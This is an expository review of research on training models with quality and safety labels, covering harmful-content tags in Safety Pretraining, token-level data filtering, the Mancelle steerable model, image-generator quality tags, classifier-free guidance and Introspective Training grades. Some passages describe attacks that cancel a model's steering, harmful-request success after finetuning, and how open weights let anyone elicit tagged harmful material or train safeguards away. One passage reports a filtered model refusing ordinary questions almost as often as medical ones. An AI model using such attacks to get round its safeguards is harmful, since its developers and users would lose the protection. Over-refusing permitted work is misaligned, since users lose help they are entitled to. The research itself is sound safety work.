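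*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is open research on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers combined several changes to the training data with a tag for harmful content. Two classifiers rated each text's risk from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher rating. They inserted the tag at random positions in texts judged unsafe, making up 5% of the length, and never in safe texts.

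The tag can appear anywhere in a harmful passage, so the model learns p(tag | text so far), the probability that the passage it is reading is harmful, instead of being conditioned on the tag in the usual sense. Maini and colleagues use this estimate during generation. Their decoding method keeps several candidate continuations, discards the half for which the tag is most likely to be the next token, and continues with the most probable of the rest. This resembles best-of-n sampling, with the model scoring its own candidates.

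They report how often each model went along with harmful requests after ordinary finetuning on school mathematics. They chose this test because harmless finetuning can wear away safety training. Before the finetuning, every model had looked nearly perfect.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest rating | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
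| The same plus refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same plus articles of moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags | 8.4% |

In the second row, the model trained only on the safest text was easier to misuse than one trained on everything, which is the clearest argument against filtering alone. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to see unsafe material to learn how to respond to it.

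The tags' effect is harder to isolate. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% came from adding both the tags and, apparently, the decoding method that uses them. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only in finetuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in pretraining. They take this as evidence that the tags have to come early. But the 8% is also the full method's score, so the model with tags in pretraining seems to have had the rewritten data too, which may explain some of the gap.

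### Removing tokens instead of marking them

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reached a more favorable conclusion about removal. They wanted to train a model without a particular kind of dangerous knowledge, and used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They used a classifier to identify medical tokens. The experiment didn't include quality labels or control tokens, so it doesn't show whether labelling beats removal, but it does compare two relevant ways of withholding text.

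In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. In removal, a placeholder token replaces them, so the model never reads them. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at predicting medical text. At the largest size, removal cut this effective computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for dropping whole documents. Further training also took about four times as long to restore the missing knowledge after removal as after masking. Reading unwanted text evidently teaches a model something even when the loss ignores it, and with a quality label the model is also trained to predict that text.

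Removal did not make the model harder to control either. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model pretrained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing ordinary questions more often. The model pretrained with masking refused slightly less often than the baseline. The model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

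These results seem to conflict with the 43.8% in *Safety Pretraining*, but Rathi and Radford give a plausible explanation. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, so it easily learns to refuse. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in hostile arrangements, which a model can't recognise if it has never seen them. If so, it is better to remove knowledge that nobody should get from the model, but to keep and mark examples of behaviour that it has to recognise.

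### The case for labels as a safety method

AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, have argued that labelling text during pretraining is a promising way to do this. Korbak and colleagues call for developers to move beyond imitation from the start of training. Maini and colleagues write that "alignment is not unlearning". In their view, a model picks up bad habits during pretraining and later training only hides them, so the habits return under pressure. A model trained on labelled text learns to tell good text from bad while it learns to write, with little loss of ability.

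The arithmetic in the first section adds a reason that these papers don't give. Conditioning on a label that covers 96% of the text can multiply the average amount of harm that the scorer misses by at most 1.04. Over twenty sentences with independent labels, the factor is at most about 2.3. A reinforcement-learning method that optimizes hard for a faulty score has no such limit. The limit for labels holds only if the model conditions exactly on the label.

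Rathi and Radford agree that a capability is very hard to remove once a model has it, so they prefer filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data to labelling it. A model trained on labelled data still learns from all the bad text, and its "bad" token makes that material easy to elicit. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can supply that token or train the safeguards away. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is imprecise and should not be the only protection.

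Another objection is that a developer has to choose the scorer before pretraining. If the scorer marks the wrong thing, as a privacy scorer does when it penalises the names of cities, the developer has to train again from the beginning. The evidence also comes from models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those in commercial use. Even if the label is ideal, the rest of the text can override it.

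### How the surrounding text outweighs a label

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the conflict with the example of a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that reads only text has to infer which source it is imitating. If f stands for the source, its prediction for the next token is

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, f) · p(f | text)

with the sum running over the possible sources. The last factor is the model's belief about the source, and whoever writes the text controls it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit are enough to shift the model into writing like Reddit.

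A quality label in the training text is only one piece of evidence about the text that follows, and later sentences can outweigh it. Suppose the "good" label is right 99% of the time, so the odds that a labelled text is good start at 99 to 1, and each sentence that follows is four times as likely in bad text as in good. After three such sentences, the odds are down to about 1.5 to 1, and after four they are about 2.6 to 1 against. At that point the text has probably been mislabelled, so a model that has learned the corpus perfectly usually continues in the bad style. This happens sooner when the label is less precise.

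A label is harder to override when a fresh one comes before every sentence. But good sentences cluster, so training contains few examples of a "good" label after a long run of bad text, and the network has little chance to learn what to do there. Relying on the label also lowers the loss very little on ordinary documents, because a few words often reveal as much as the label does, as in the example of Reddit posts that begin with "I".

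### A separate channel for the labels

Mancelle, the model that Castillo and colleagues built in response, processes labels and text in separate networks. An encoder processes only the labels, and a decoder uses the encoder's output as it writes the text. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the text can't alter the encoder's representation of the label. The text still influences what the decoder writes next, so the decoder may not follow the label.

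The labels describe content in far more detail than "good" or "bad". They come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Castillo and colleagues applied one with about 65,000 features to Google's Gemma 3 model. After discarding the poor features and merging similar ones, they had 844 units for the 3-billion-parameter version of Mancelle, each with a written description. For every stretch of about 256 tokens, the encoder receives some units that are present in the text and some that are absent. The vocabulary is broad enough that a developer can decide after training what to steer toward, which answers part of the objection about commitment.

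They also spliced together segments of text so that the earlier text was a poorer guide to what came next and the network would have to use the labels. They wanted to increase the information that the labels give about the next segment beyond what the earlier text already gives. Ordinary documents offer little of this information, for the reason given above. Spliced documents offer more, so a network that ignores the labels predicts the next segment noticeably worse.

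When nobody supplies a label, the decoder predicts the units for the next segment and the model conditions on that prediction. To steer, a user blends the prediction with a target taken either from example texts or from a one-sentence description that a small additional network translates into units. The translation is rough. On concepts the network had not seen, the similarity between translated and example-based targets was 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.03 from simply matching the descriptions.

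Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts. A judge model rated how strongly each reply showed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Their closest comparison was Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they finetuned on Mancelle's finetuning data without the conversations that demonstrate steering. Mancelle showed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did with any of four standard techniques, including ordinary instructions in the prompt and separate finetuning for each concept. Only adding a vector to Pythia's activations came close, and only at strengths that ruined the replies. Mancelle also roughly matched prompting on two much better-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, though its replies were of lower overall quality.

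One baseline, a version of Pythia with extra finetuning on conversations in which an instruction names the concept to express, steered more strongly than Mancelle. It lost this advantage when an attacker tried to cancel the steering. Castillo and colleagues tested attackers who could only add text and see the replies, and attackers who could also use the model's weights to choose what to add. The table gives the share of the concept score that remained after one attack of the first kind, and the range of shares that remained after two attacks of the second kind.

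| Model and steering method | Attacker without the weights | Attacker with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, target from examples | 92% | 81–91% |
| Mancelle, target from a description | 88% | 81–92% |
| Pythia, finetuned to follow a concept instruction | 85% | 33–42% |
| Pythia, finetuned to follow a list of units | 73% | 33–42% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary prompting | 26% | about half or less |
| SmolLM3, ordinary prompting | 19% | about half or less |

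The fourth row gives the most direct evidence on the separate channel. Pythia received the same units as Mancelle, but as words in its prompt, and an attacker with access to the weights removed most of its steering. However, Pythia was trained on the units only in finetuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. A cleaner comparison used two models of about 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe, one with the separate encoder and one without. After the various attacks, the model with the encoder kept concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50 on a scale of 0 to 2, and the other kept at most 0.83.

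The protection covers attacks made through the text. Attacks that write directly into the network's internal activity weakened Mancelle about as much as the other models. Text attacks might also get around the protection when nobody fixes the units, by influencing the model's own prediction of them. Castillo and colleagues expect that this would take access to the weights.

None of the tests involved a quality label. The concepts concerned content and style, so the results show that a label can keep its effect even when the context works against it, but leave open whether labels could also make excellent answers common. Mancelle scored slightly below Pythia on general benchmarks, with 35.0% against 38.6% on the MMLU knowledge test and 14.0% against 15.2% on HumanEval. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because their model saw the same 54 billion tokens of text nearly ten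 times. They had kept the corpus small to limit labelling and storage. They estimate that labelling a full corpus of 500 billion tokens, with no repeats, would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

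## Quality tags in image generators

With image generators, ordinary users type quality labels themselves. These models train on captioned pictures and then produce a picture for a new caption, so any word that tends to accompany good pictures can serve as a label. Civitai's *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, an article by the maker of an image model, gives "masterpiece", "best quality" and "hd" as examples. People write these words in captions, the model learns what kind of picture goes with them, and users add them to prompts to get better pictures. Developers have since introduced more systematic labels, which a scorer assigns before training, and they use guidance to strengthen their effect.

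### The LAION predictor

*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes one of the most widely used scorers, made by LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes image datasets. CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers. The scorer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. It learned the weights from ratings of contest photographs, AI-generated images and logos. Schuhmann also tried more complex scorers, some of which had slightly lower errors, but he kept the simple one because its rankings looked better to him.

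LAION then scored 2.37 billion images with English captions and published subsets above various thresholds. The last column of the table below gives the cap, 1/p(c), for a label at each threshold.

| Predicted score of at least | Images | Share of all images | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 4 |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | about 200 |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% | about 3,800 |

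The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, trained its first version on the images scoring 5 or more. This filtering could make good images at most four times as common as in the full set, and users couldn't change the threshold afterwards.

### Image size as a label

In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) replaced a size filter used in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion with a label. The filter had discarded images with a side shorter than 512 pixels, and even a 256-pixel limit would have removed 39% of SDXL's training data. Enlarging the small images would keep them, but on its own would teach the model to produce blurry pictures. The team enlarged them and also gave the network each image's original height and width as extra inputs. Users can then request a large original size.

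Podell and colleagues compared the three approaches on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by subject. They measured FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. A model trained only on the 70,000 large images scored 43.8. One trained on all images without size labels scored 39.8, and one trained on all images with size labels scored 36.5. They think the first model did badly because it had too few images and overfitted. Size labels are also exact, because software can read an image's dimensions with no judgment involved.

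SDXL also has a second network, the refiner, which was trained on high-quality, high-resolution images and handles the last steps of generation. When users chose among four models' pictures, they picked SDXL with the refiner 48.4% of the time, SDXL without it 36.9%, and one of two older versions of Stable Diffusion the rest of the time. The released refiner also accepts an aesthetic score as input, but Podell and colleagues don't discuss the score, and their user study doesn't show how much it contributes.

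### The score_9 tags

Pony Diffusion V6, a version of SDXL adapted to cartoon ponies and similar characters, has the best-documented quality tags. Its maker, AstraliteHeart, first considered using the votes that users give pictures on image boards. According to the Civitai article, those votes reflect content as well as quality, so sexual images and popular characters score higher. Scores also depend on the picture's age and the site, so a score of 100 may be exceptional on one site and average on another.

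AstraliteHeart rated about 20,000 images by hand, from 1 to 5, over several weeks, and trained a small model to predict these ratings from CLIP embeddings. This model scored every available image. The scores determined which images entered the training set and which tag went at the front of each caption, with "score_9" marking the best images.

In version 5, each image had a single tag. A request for score_8 returned only pictures from the 80–90% range, but AstraliteHeart wanted users to be able to request everything above 80%. Version 6 therefore used cumulative tags. A top image had score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up and so on down to score_4_up, and an image one grade lower had score_8, score_7_up and so on.

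The network learned the whole string as a single sign of a good picture. The Civitai article compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. AstraliteHeart discovered the problem more than halfway through three months of training and continued the run. Users of version 6 paste all six tags into their prompts because score_9 alone has a much weaker effect.

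This outcome was likely because every score_9 in the training captions came with the same five tags, so nothing in the data tied the meaning to score_9 in particular. According to the article's list of tags, score_8_up appeared only on images that also had score_9, so the network could not have learned that it meant "80% and above" either. StarCoder's developers avoided the first problem by including each piece of metadata independently at random.

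### The guidance formula

Even a perfect top-10% tag can make a picture at most ten times as likely. Guidance removes this limit. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised the version in common use, which aims to sample in proportion to

p(x|c) · p(c|x)ʷ

where w is a strength that the user chooses. At w = 0 this is ordinary conditioning. By Bayes' rule, p(x|c) is itself proportional to p(x) · p(c|x), so the guided distribution is

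p(x) · p(c|x)¹⁺ʷ / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · p(c|x)¹⁺ʷ

and the sum runs over all outputs. Since p(c|x) is at most 1, the multiplier on any output is at most 1/Z. At w = 0, Z equals p(c), which gives the usual cap. Raising w shrinks Z, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the cap rises.

Guidance would greatly change the first section's worked example. In that example, one output in 10,000 is excellent, and the scorer labels each excellent output with probability 0.9 and each ordinary one with probability 0.005.

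| w | Cap on any output's multiplier | Excellent share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | about 2,300 | 19% |
| 1 | about 9,400 | 76% |
| 2 | about 13,700 | 99.8% |

These gains assume that the scorer's mistakes are random, so that scoring the same ordinary output again would almost certainly not repeat the mistake. Guidance then works like requiring the label several times. If the scorer is instead a fixed rule that always mislabels the same 0.5% of ordinary outputs, p(c|x) is 1 for those outputs. Raising it to a power leaves it at 1, so the excellent share stays at 1.8% for every w. An automatic scorer gives the same image the same score each time, so most of its mistakes are fixed rather than random.

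Guidance also weakens the safety guarantee for quantilizers. Suppose one base output in a million is harmful and the scorer always gives it the desired label. Ordinary conditioning would raise its rate to about one in 5,000, and guidance with w = 2 would raise it to about one in 70.

### Why variety falls

To apply the formula, a developer trains one network both with and without labels by blanking out the label for a random 10% or 20% of the training images. These image generators are diffusion models, so they remove noise in steps, and the software runs the network twice at each one. If ε(z, c) is the network's estimate of the noise in the unfinished picture z when it has the label, and ε(z) its estimate without the label, the sampler uses

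(1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

This moves the picture past the labelled estimate, in the direction away from the unlabelled one. Running the network twice roughly doubles the cost.

The result only approximates the formula. If the network were exact, the difference between its two estimates would correspond to p(c|z), the probability of the label given the unfinished picture. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two imperfect estimates need not correspond to any classifier. The sampler also applies the formula to noisy pictures at every step, which differs from applying it once to finished ones because raising probabilities to a power and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding the noise first.

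Ho and Salimans tested strengths from 0 to 4 on ImageNet, using each photograph's subject as the label. Besides FID, they reported the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier is confident about what each image shows. The table gives their results for 128×128-pixel images.

| w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
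| 1 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both measures. Beyond w = 0.3, the images kept becoming easier to recognise, but the set as a whole became less like real photographs. At w = 1, FID was worse than with no guidance. Strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours.

The formula explains most of this. A higher exponent favours the outputs for which the label is most certain, even over others that fit it almost as well. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, Ho and Salimans show that each class moves away from the other two and shrinks into a smaller region. Strong guidance makes an unmistakable picture of a malamute more probable than a good picture of a malamute that could be mistaken for a husky. Individual images improve by the scorer's standard but become more alike. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between matching the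 label and producing varied images.

FID isn't a complete measure of quality, because it improves as images look more like ordinary ones. SDXL had a worse FID than the two older versions of Stable Diffusion, although users clearly preferred its pictures. So a high FID at large w is partly an intended effect of guidance, which moves the output away from ordinary images.

### Guidance in language models

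*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to text, treating the whole prompt as the label. The software computes each possible next token's probability with and without the prompt, then raises the probability of tokens that the prompt makes more likely. Language models can already continue text without a prompt, so they need no special training for this. The sampler rescales the probabilities at every token, so here too the result only approximates the formula for the whole text.

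Sanchez and colleagues count ordinary conditioning as a strength of 1, so their strengths are one higher than w. At w = 0.5, guidance raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had scored 77.9%. Sanchez and colleagues also compared guided models with unguided models twice the size on nine benchmarks. The two did not differ significantly on five, the guided model did better on two, and the larger model did better on two. Guidance therefore saves memory but little computation, since it doubles the work per token.

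Some results got worse. The same LLaMA model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. On arithmetic problems that require step-by-step reasoning, strong guidance produced more answers in the correct format but fewer correct answers.

They also asked people to compare guided and unguided replies to instructions such as "write a sad response". At a guidance strength of w = 2, people judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better 75% of the time. Relevance to the user's question stayed about the same at that strength but declined above it. Guidance also lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its spread, from 5.4 to 4.7.

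The results on code bear most directly on rare outputs. Sanchez and colleagues ran three code models on HumanEval. The smallest of the three, with 350 million parameters, solved its problems at these rates:

| w | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Weak guidance slightly improved results on the first attempt, but guidance at every strength reduced the number of problems solved in 100 attempts. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the unguided model solved occasionally and the guided model never solved. Guidance can remove a rare correct program because that program may not be the one most typical of the prompt. They report identical figures for the two larger code models, so one set is probably a copying error. They guided toward the prompt, not a quality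 label, so they did not test whether a "correct" label would preserve the rare solutions.

### Guidance as policy improvement

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that guidance can raise average reward in principle. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings on average than the recorded player's usual behaviour in the same situation. If each action's probability is multiplied by a factor that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, the new behaviour earns at least as much on average as the recorded player's. Raising the factor to a positive power preserves both properties, so the result holds at every guidance strength.

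They also connect guidance to ordinary reinforcement learning, which often maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded behaviour. The best solution multiplies each action's probability under that behaviour by exp(advantage/β). If the label's probability is proportional to exp(advantage), this is the guided distribution with 1 + w = 1/β. Strong guidance therefore corresponds to reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for departing from the data. A user can adjust w after training, whereas most reinforcement learning methods need a new training run for each β.

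Frans and colleagues first tested this on 17 simulated control tasks, labelling an action "good" if its estimated advantage was zero or more. On a robot-arm task called "square", the guided model succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for a method that weights examples by advantage. In one large maze it did worse, at 75.0% against 98.3%. Changing w improved performance, although in theory it shouldn't matter with a yes-or-no label, because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged. This is presumably because a network's estimates lie between 0 and 1.

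In 24 further tasks, they used the goal the agent should reach as the label. The average success rate rose from about 17% with plain conditioning to 22% at w = 2. Success rose from 4% to 30% in the hardest point maze but fell in three tasks. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and all the tests were in simulation. Performance generally rose with w, but in some tasks it collapsed when w was too high.

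### What aesthetic scores favour

Guidance amplifies whatever a scorer measures, and research suggests that the LAION predictor measures a fairly specific taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the predictor's training data to three groups of raters.

| Source of ratings | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
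| Photography contests, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Members of an English-language contest site | 210 |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Logos | 26,730 | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

Among the AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. The dataset's creators warn that the volunteers' taste leans toward fantasy and technology. The contest photographers rated each picture against others on a set theme, such as skyscapes, so their scores aren't comparable across themes. The predictor learned only each picture's average score, and a picture that divides people can have the same average as one that everybody finds acceptable. The researchers who collected the contest ratings found that pictures on which voters disagreed tended to be unconventional.

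To see which images score highly, Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that score at least 6.5. About 3% of the collection reaches that threshold, so a label for it could make any type of image at most about 34 times as common. Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, has 214 works in the collection and 208 reach the threshold, so the label would make his work about 33 times as common. One of Pablo Picasso's 762 works reaches it, so the label would make his work about 22 times rarer. No work by Andy Warhol or Salvador Dalí reaches it.

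They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian departments. This may be partly because many works in those departments are three-dimensional objects, and the predictor tends to score flat pictures higher.

Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images scored above and below 6.5 in LAION's own data. Captions that mention women were more likely than chance to be above the threshold, and captions that mention men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The comparison covers only the captions, many of which don't describe the people in the image.

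*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) instead altered individual images and measured how the ratings from four scorers, including LAION's, changed. It attributes the scorers' preferences to image fidelity, not demographic traits. The two results can both be true, because a scorer's ratings may barely change when someone alters a person's appearance in one picture, yet filtering by those ratings may still admit more pictures of some groups if those pictures tend to be in a style it rates highly. The paper also cites a 2026 audit in which optimising images for such scorers made pictures of women more sexual.

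Strong guidance would turn a moderate preference for one style into near-uniformity. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often, and the scorer tags pictures in the first style as high quality with probability 0.9 and those in the second with probability 0.6. With ordinary conditioning on the high-quality tag, 60% of pictures are in the first style. A guidance weight of w = 1 raises this to 69%, and w = 7 raises it to 96%.

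Pony Diffusion's tags have an even narrower basis, the ratings of one person. AstraliteHeart left artists' names out of the captions so that the model would not copy their styles, while acknowledging that these names bring a "strong quality bias". The score tags also introduced a bias, and the Civitai article suggests trying prompts without them when using an add-on for a particular style. In *Pony scoring system concerns*, a forum discussion of a newer model with similar tags, a user called shiboishi complained that they impose one recognisable look and overpower artist tags. shiboishi also said that requesting a lower score weakens the look but makes anatomy and composition worse. This is one person's impression, but a single score would have this effect. If the top grade covers both sound anatomy and the rater's preferred shading, the model cannot supply one without the other.

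## Quality grades written by a judge model: Introspective Training

The scorers that rate images return only a number, but a language model can grade a document against written criteria and explain the grade. In Introspective Training, Cui and colleagues put such grades in front of pretraining text, then tested the resulting models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The good and bad tokens of 2023 were meant to suppress unwanted text, and the web-address experiments mostly looked for faster learning. The Introspective Training experiments test capability directly, by checking whether a model solves more problems when the user asks for high quality.

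### What the judge rewards

The judge is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Its instructions list five criteria: writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency. The judge reasons about a document, scores each criterion from 1 to 5, and then gives an overall score with a critique of one or two sentences. It chooses the overall score itself instead of combining the five scores with a formula.

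In the paper's examples, the grade seems to measure how closely a text resembles a well-organised lesson for advanced students. An answer about whether dogs are heavier than cats, with hypotheses, a t-test and a p-value, got 5 on every criterion. A correct worksheet on the statement "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California" got 3 overall, and only 2 for expertise, because its logic is elementary. An algebra solution got 4 even though the problem was missing its denominator and the solution could only end by asking for it.

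The five overall scores become the words "low", "medium-low", "medium", "medium-high" and "high", in square brackets. In a second version, the critique itself goes in front of the document. The training loss covers both the prefix and the text. At test time, the user puts a grade or a critique in front of the question.

### Results from scratch

Cui and colleagues trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens of Dolmino, a data mixture assembled for the open Olmo models. They graded only two parts of it, the mathematics corpus Crane Math and the programming corpus Crane Code. The models answered each question without seeing solved examples.

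| Test | Content | Standard pretraining | With grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple-choice questions | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 58.1 | 56.1 |
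| RACE | Reading comprehension | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | | 43.1 | 48.7 |

Almost nine-tenths of the gain comes from mathematics and programming. The RACE score hardly changed, and the ARC-Challenge score fell by two points. The table gives no error margins, so the small differences may be noise, but the gains of 12 and 14 points on mathematics are surely too large to be.

Cui and colleagues raised the share of Crane Math in the training mixture from 5.5% to 11.7% and cut ordinary web pages from 21.5% to 7.5%, because they expected grades to be more informative on mathematics and code. The baseline trained on the same mixture, so the comparison is fair, but the gain could be much smaller on a corpus made mostly of web pages.

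### With and without the prefix

Most of the paper's detailed results come from a second run, which started from a model already trained on 95 billion unlabelled tokens. Training continued on the same Dolmino mixture, again with grades on the two Crane corpora. With the best grade as its prefix, the graded model averaged 53.1, compared with 46.8 for standard training. The next table shows the graded model's results with each prefix.

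| Prefix at test time | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| "low" | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| "medium-low" | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| "medium" | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| "medium-high" | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| "high" | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

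Without a prefix, the graded model's average matches the baseline's to the first decimal place. Training with grades apparently did not improve unlabelled output, whereas training with web addresses did. A model that conditioned exactly on the grades would also show no gain without a prefix, because it would average over mediocre documents as well as good ones.

The match is looser when the model continues training on a single graded corpus. After training on Swallow Code, another programming corpus, the graded model scored 40.1 on MBPP without a prefix, against 49.6 for the baseline. Every document in that corpus had a grade, so a prompt without one no longer resembled the model's recent training text.

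In the table, "low" does as well on MBPP as any other grade and more than nine points better than no prefix. Only the Crane documents, about 22% of the training tokens, carried grades, so any grade marked a document as Crane material. On MBPP the prefix therefore worked as a source label, much like a web address. The grade itself mattered on MATH, where the score rose from 36.3 with "low" to 51.6 with "medium-high".

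### Grading everything, and the GSM8K problem

Cui and colleagues also compared grading the whole mixture with grading only the Crane corpora. The averages were 53.2 and 53.1, which they present as evidence that grading 15% of the data is enough. The 15% is a share of distinct text (16.4 of 106 billion tokens), and the graded share of training tokens was higher because the run went through Crane Math about twice.

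Three-quarters of the average improvement from grading everything came from one test, GSM8K. The model trained with grades everywhere scored 68.5 on it, compared with 41.2 for the one with grades on the Crane corpora and 29.7 for the baseline. Dolmino contains GSM8K's training problems, and Cui and colleagues suggest that grading them directly reinforced the prefix on that test. The average over the other seven tests is 49.3 for the baseline, 51.1 with grades everywhere and 54.7 with grades on the Crane corpora.

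So grading less text worked better, at least on the other tests. Cui and colleagues think that grades on web pages are noisier, which makes the label less informative. Another possible explanation is that the label also marks a document's source. If every document has a grade, a grade no longer indicates Crane material, and the model loses that part of the benefit.

### How the prefix was chosen

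Cui and colleagues chose the best prefix by trying the candidates on the benchmarks themselves. In the Dolmino run with partial grading, all the headline scores use "medium-high", the grade with the best average. For models that continued training on a single corpus, they report each test's score with the grade that did best on it. The baseline could use the same prefixes or none, so the gap between it and the models trained with grades can't come from a phrase that would help any model.

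The procedure still favors the graded model. Its scores change a lot with the prefix, so it has more to gain from a search over prefixes than a model that barely reacts to them. A user with a new problem also has no answer key to run the search with. Most people would ask for "high", which gives different results on the single-corpus runs.

| Test | Best grade | Gain over the baseline with the best grade | Gain with "high" |
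|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | "medium" | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| MATH | "medium-high" | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| HumanEval | "medium-low" | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| MBPP | "medium-low" | 11.0 | 0.7 |

On mathematics, the obvious request works nearly as well as the best one. On code, it gives almost nothing.

Critiques gave the researchers more options to test than grades did. They had Anthropic's Claude write 50 critiques typical of the training data, such as "A masterclass in technical documentation", and tested the model trained on critiques with each one on the benchmarks. With the best critique, it averaged 55.7, which was 2.6 points more than the model trained on grades. Cui and colleagues conclude that written feedback works better than a one-word grade.

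But critiques in the prompt also helped the baseline, which had never seen one in training. Its average rose from 46.8 to 49.6, with MATH going from 39.6 to 48.7 and HumanEval from 37.2 to 46.0. Training on critiques added 6.1 points over a baseline given the same prompts, and training on grades added 6.3. If GSM8K is again left out, critiques beat grades by only 0.4 points, and their lead over the baseline with critiques falls to 2.7. Much of the benefit of critiques comes from ordinary prompting, which needs no graded pretraining data.

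### Stronger models

The gains also have to hold up in models that are already good. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model after 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of training and continued each version for up to 34 billion tokens on a mathematics or programming corpus. They emphasise the comparison between continuing with and without grades, but the models' scores before continued training matter just as much.

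| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Continued without grades | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Continued with grades | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Continued without grades | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Continued with grades | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

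The 59.7 follows from the 10.3-point gap that the paper gives for HumanEval.

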